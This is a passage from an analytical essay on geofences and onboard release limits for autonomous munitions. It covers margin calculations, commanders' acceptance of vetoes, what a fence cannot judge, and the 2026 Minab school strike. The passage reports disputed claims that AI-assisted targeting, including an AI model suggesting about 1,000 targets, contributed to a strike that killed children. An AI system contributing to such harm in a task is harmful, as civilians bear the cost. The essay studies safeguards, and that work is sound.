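Some weapons do have a recovery after release. A guided bomb may be able to steer to a fallback point, as the Golden Horde bombs did, and a loitering munition can turn away. Cluster munitions scatter small explosives called submunitions. Smith (2016), in *Controlling Humans and Machines*, describes advanced ones that each seek a single target and can destroy or deactivate themselves. The pilot who drops them cannot turn these restrictions off. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions uses these features,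 among others, to separate permitted weapons from banned ones, so a treaty can favor weapons with onboard limits.

The remaining civil recovery, crashing the vehicle, carries over badly. NASA's researchers argued that losing an unmanned aircraft is not in itself catastrophic, because the harm depends on what it hits. With a warhead on board, the harm also depends on whether the fuze has armed. If it has not, the warhead should not explode on impact, but it would still endanger whoever finds it. If the fuze has armed, cutting the power over a town could set off the warhead there.

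A sensible order of recoveries for a loitering munition would be to keep the warhead unarmed, turn away, fly to a fallback area, and crash only when nothing else works. Safeguard, by contrast, goes straight from a warning to ending the flight. Its independence is worth copying, but its termination device would need to make the warhead safe before bringing the vehicle down.

### How much room the margin takes up in a town

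Any flight limit also needs a margin, and armed aircraft need a wide one. In the fixed-wing version of the warning distance that Balachandran and colleagues proposed, the turn radius replaces the braking distance. For a weapon, it makes sense to add the radius $R$ within which its explosion could hurt people:

$$d = \frac{v^2}{g\tan\theta} + v\Delta + 2\sigma + R$$

A munition that flies at $v$ = 40 metres per second and banks at $\theta$ = 45 degrees needs about 163 metres to turn. If its position updates every $\Delta$ = 0.2 seconds with an error of $\sigma$ = 2 metres, the delay adds 8 metres and the error adds 4. An assumed weapon-effects radius of 50 metres brings the total to 225 metres.

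A release or arming limit could have a much narrower margin. If the fuze can keep the warhead safe until the last moment, the munition does not have to turn before the boundary. Without the turn, the margin is 62 metres.

The table shows how much of a square stay-in region remains usable with each margin. "Usable" means that the munition can be there on any heading, or with its warhead armed, without triggering the monitor. The school in the third row occupies a 60 by 60 metre plot and has its own stay-out region.

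| Stay-in region | Usable if the munition has to turn away (225 m) | Usable if the warhead only has to stay unarmed (62 m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km square | 60% | 88% |
| 1 km square | 30% | 77% |
| 1 km square with a school in the middle | 9% | 74% |
| 500 m square | 1% | 57% |

With the wider margin, one school removes most of what was left of a square kilometre, leaving 9 per cent. About half of that is a strip 20 metres wide around the edge, and the rest is in the four corners. Most towns have more than one protected building per square kilometre, so a commander who applied this margin honestly would often find nowhere for the munition to operate. That may be the right result in a town full of civilians, but it also creates pressure to shrink the margin.

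A monitor could use the space better by taking the heading into account. A munition that meets the fence at an angle of 30 degrees needs only about 22 metres to turn parallel to it, instead of 163. Even then, the smallest square in which the munition could circle continuously is 450 metres wide, and only one circular path fits inside it.

The 225-metre figure is also optimistic. It assumes that the munition is already banked when it starts to turn, and a second spent rolling could add up to 40 metres. A quarter turn takes 6.4 seconds, and in that time a wind of 8 metres per second would push the munition about 51 metres towards the fence. Speed has an even larger effect. At the Switchblade 600's sprint speed of 51 metres per second, the margin grows to about 329 metres, which leaves 12 per cent of an empty square kilometre usable.

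Flight tests support the basic manoeuvre. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), pilots of the X-62A flew towards a geofence while the Guardrails system also enforced an altitude floor and a g-force limit. The system rolled the jet until it flew parallel to the fence, and gave control back when the pilot turned away. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the system's calculated g-force stayed within the limit, but the g-force measured on board went slightly over it. A small overshoot in g-force is usually tolerable, but under F3269 a similar overshoot into a hospital's stay-out region would be a failure of the whole system, so the designer has to leave a margin for it.

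An opponent can widen the margin further by jamming or falsifying satellite signals. Carey replies that inertial navigation and an onboard clock keep working under jamming, that engineers can measure how quickly the position drifts, and that a weapon should not act autonomously in a cell once the uncertainty in its position is too large for that cell. This is sound engineering, but it reduces the area in which the weapon can be used. If the position drifted by 30 metres a minute, ten minutes of jamming would add 300 metres to the margin, and a square kilometre would have no usable area left for a munition that had to turn away. False signals are worse than jamming because the munition may not detect them. A weapon that disarms whenever its position is uncertain is the safest for civilians, but an opponent can easily disarm it by interfering with the signals.

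### Whether commanders would accept a veto

A fail-safe that aborts attacks will sometimes abort a lawful and urgent one. Smith, who writes about machines that restrict force rather than start it, suggests that geofencing might prevent attacks on hospitals or friendly units. He also suggests that a person and a machine could each be able to block an attack, so that a human decision to kill would be necessary but not sufficient. But he warns that a machine that failed to recognise a threat could leave soldiers unable to defend themselves or others.

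He also describes a precedent from the early Cold War, when, according to the nuclear-weapons scholar Jeffrey Lewis, the US Air Force generally resisted technical safeguards on its weapons because they might make the weapons harder to use in a conflict. Smith mentions the story that Strategic Air Command set a missile launch code to eight zeros, which the Air Force denies, only as an illustration of this attitude if it were true.

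Commanders might object to a monitor that wrongly blocks even a small share of attacks. Suppose they propose 1,000 attacks, one of which would mistakenly break the limit. A monitor that catches nine in ten bad attacks but also blocks 1 per cent of the good ones would issue about 11 vetoes, about 10 of them wrong, and people would soon switch it off. If it blocked only one good attack in 10,000, about nine in ten of its vetoes would be right. A position check can plausibly reach that rate over open ground, but a check on the target's identity probably can't, which is another reason to begin with position.

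Auto GCAS gained acceptance by acting so late that pilots rarely notice it. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) also lists an "understandable response" among the principles that make Auto GCAS safe, meaning that the pilot should have an acceptable grasp of what it is doing. A release limit could meet this standard by showing the operator which boundary blocked the attack. But Auto GCAS has the advantage of protecting the pilot who puts up with it, while a release limit inconveniences soldiers to protect strangers. Stay-out regions around friendly troops would probably be the easiest to introduce, and they need the same equipment as regions around hospitals.

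The way a system recovers also affects whether it is accepted. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes recovery guardrails, which only prevent a violation, from reversionary ones, which switch to a simpler controller that can also finish the mission. In a munition, a recovery guardrail would abandon the attack. A reversionary one might keep circling and ask an operator to take over, or switch to a target a person had approved in advance. Commanders would presumably prefer the reversionary kind, but it is safe only if any substitute attack passes the same position check and the information behind the earlier approval is still current.

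Any veto on weapon release is hardest to justify when soldiers are in immediate danger. One solution is to exempt self-defence weapons and limit only munitions that search for targets over a wide area, where an abort usually means a missed opportunity and seldom a death. Another is to allow an override, but it gives little protection if a single operator can use it in a hurry.

### What a fence cannot judge

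Wood's article describes critics' core objection as autonomous weapons' inability to reliably tell lawful from unlawful targets. A geofence does not resolve this objection because it does not distinguish soldiers from civilians inside its boundary, though it can confine the weapon to places where mistakes are less likely to kill civilians. Civil geofencing therefore carries over to the part of a strike limit that concerns the target's location, but not to the part that concerns what the target is.

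*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes a similar distinction in more general terms, stating that existing work on runtime assurance provides stronger safety arguments, within defined models of a system, than the paper can claim for open-ended moral concepts. "Inside this polygon" belongs to a defined model, but "excessive harm to civilians" does not, as the invented table in Arkin's governor showed. The paper's proposed scheme, which combines an enforced boundary with preserved evidence and an independently authorised restart, is still untested.

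Smith raises a subtler difficulty, that an onboard restriction can make an autonomous attack look as if a person controlled it. Suppose a commander launches a munition at a broad area and relies on software to exclude everything that is not a lawful target. Formally, a person has started the attack and a machine has restricted it, but in practice the machine has chosen whom to attack. Smith's example is the radar-hunting Harpy, which could be described either way.

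How much of the target choice the commander makes depends on the size of the fenced area. A commander who draws a polygon containing one tank and nothing else has effectively chosen the target, whereas a polygon covering a city leaves that choice to the software. The same geofence system enforces both polygons equally well, so its reliability is not evidence of human control.

Smith also expects people to rely on such systems, since a commander who trusts a machine to block unlawful strikes may be more willing to order doubtful ones. If a fence halved the expected harm per attack and commanders then launched twice as many attacks, civilians would be no safer. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for weapons. A military that adopted release limits could check whether proposed attacks near protected sites increased afterwards.

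Carey concedes that deciding how to classify each cell, and keeping the classification right as the battle moves, is "the real work". He expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells, and would welcome machine-drafted maps as long as people make the final decision. But a staff that has to approve hundreds of these cells an hour would be in the same position as the operators he describes, who approve targets faster than they can review them. His scheme helps only if the cells are few enough, and change slowly enough, for someone to examine each one.

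### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that the strike killed 123 children. The school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, which Just Security describes as a lawful military target.

Less than two weeks later, Reuters (2026) cited two sources who thought outdated targeting data might be to blame. The New York Times (2026) reported that a fence had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed that the watchtowers near the school were gone and that it had three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still labelled the school as military when the agency passed the data to Central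 Command, the headquarters that ran the war.

The role of AI in the strike is disputed. According to Outlook India, Pentagon investigators found that reliance on AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike, along with outdated intelligence and images. Palantir, which makes the Maven system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* supports the company and points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that it was unclear what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike, according to The Next Web.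 These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources, and Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.

Whatever the software did, none of these reports suggests that the missile went astray. It apparently hit the building that the target data described. A position limit checks whether a weapon is going where people meant it to go, and here they had chosen the wrong place. The table shows what each onboard check would have done if it had worked perfectly.

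| Onboard check | Result at Minab |
|---|---|
| Stay-in region around the base, drawn from the old data | Permits the strike, because the school is inside |
| Stay-in region drawn from the base's current walls | Blocks it |
| Time limit that starts when a commander approves the area | Permits it, if the approval is recent |
| Time limit that starts when a satellite took the images | Blocks it, if the images are older than the limit |
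| Stay-out regions from a separate, current list of schools | Blocks it, if the list includes this school |

A fence could therefore have prevented the strike, but only with information that the target data lacked. Shared faults are again the problem, because a fence drawn from the same file as the target list cannot reveal a mistake in that file. The list of protected sites needs its own source and staff.

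Better information about the site existed. According to The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, an analyst had noted changes there years earlier, but investigators found that the note was missed and that the military's systems did not exchange data. Semafor reports that a fair amount of public information showed a school there. F3269 requires the input manager to report the quality of its data, including accuracy and delay. Applying that rule to the target file would have revealed a delay of roughly ten years or more.

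A working check would also have limited the military's options. A stay-out region around the school with a 50-metre margin for weapon effects would probably have covered part of the naval compound next door. A commander would then have had to use a smaller weapon, strike another part of the compound or ask permission to override the limit.

Sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, the platform worked like DJI's present warning zones. Blocking weapon release until someone had rechecked the images would have been closer to DJI's old fence. It would also have delayed many lawful strikes, and the officials presumably wanted to avoid such delays.

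Carey argues that his map cells would make such failures easier to investigate, because each boundary would have an author, a rating, a timestamp and an expiry. An investigator could then ask whether the commander had classified the cell correctly. But this would help only if someone in authority wanted the answer. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that the Minab investigation had been with a military command for months while leaders held off ordering the standard intelligence review.
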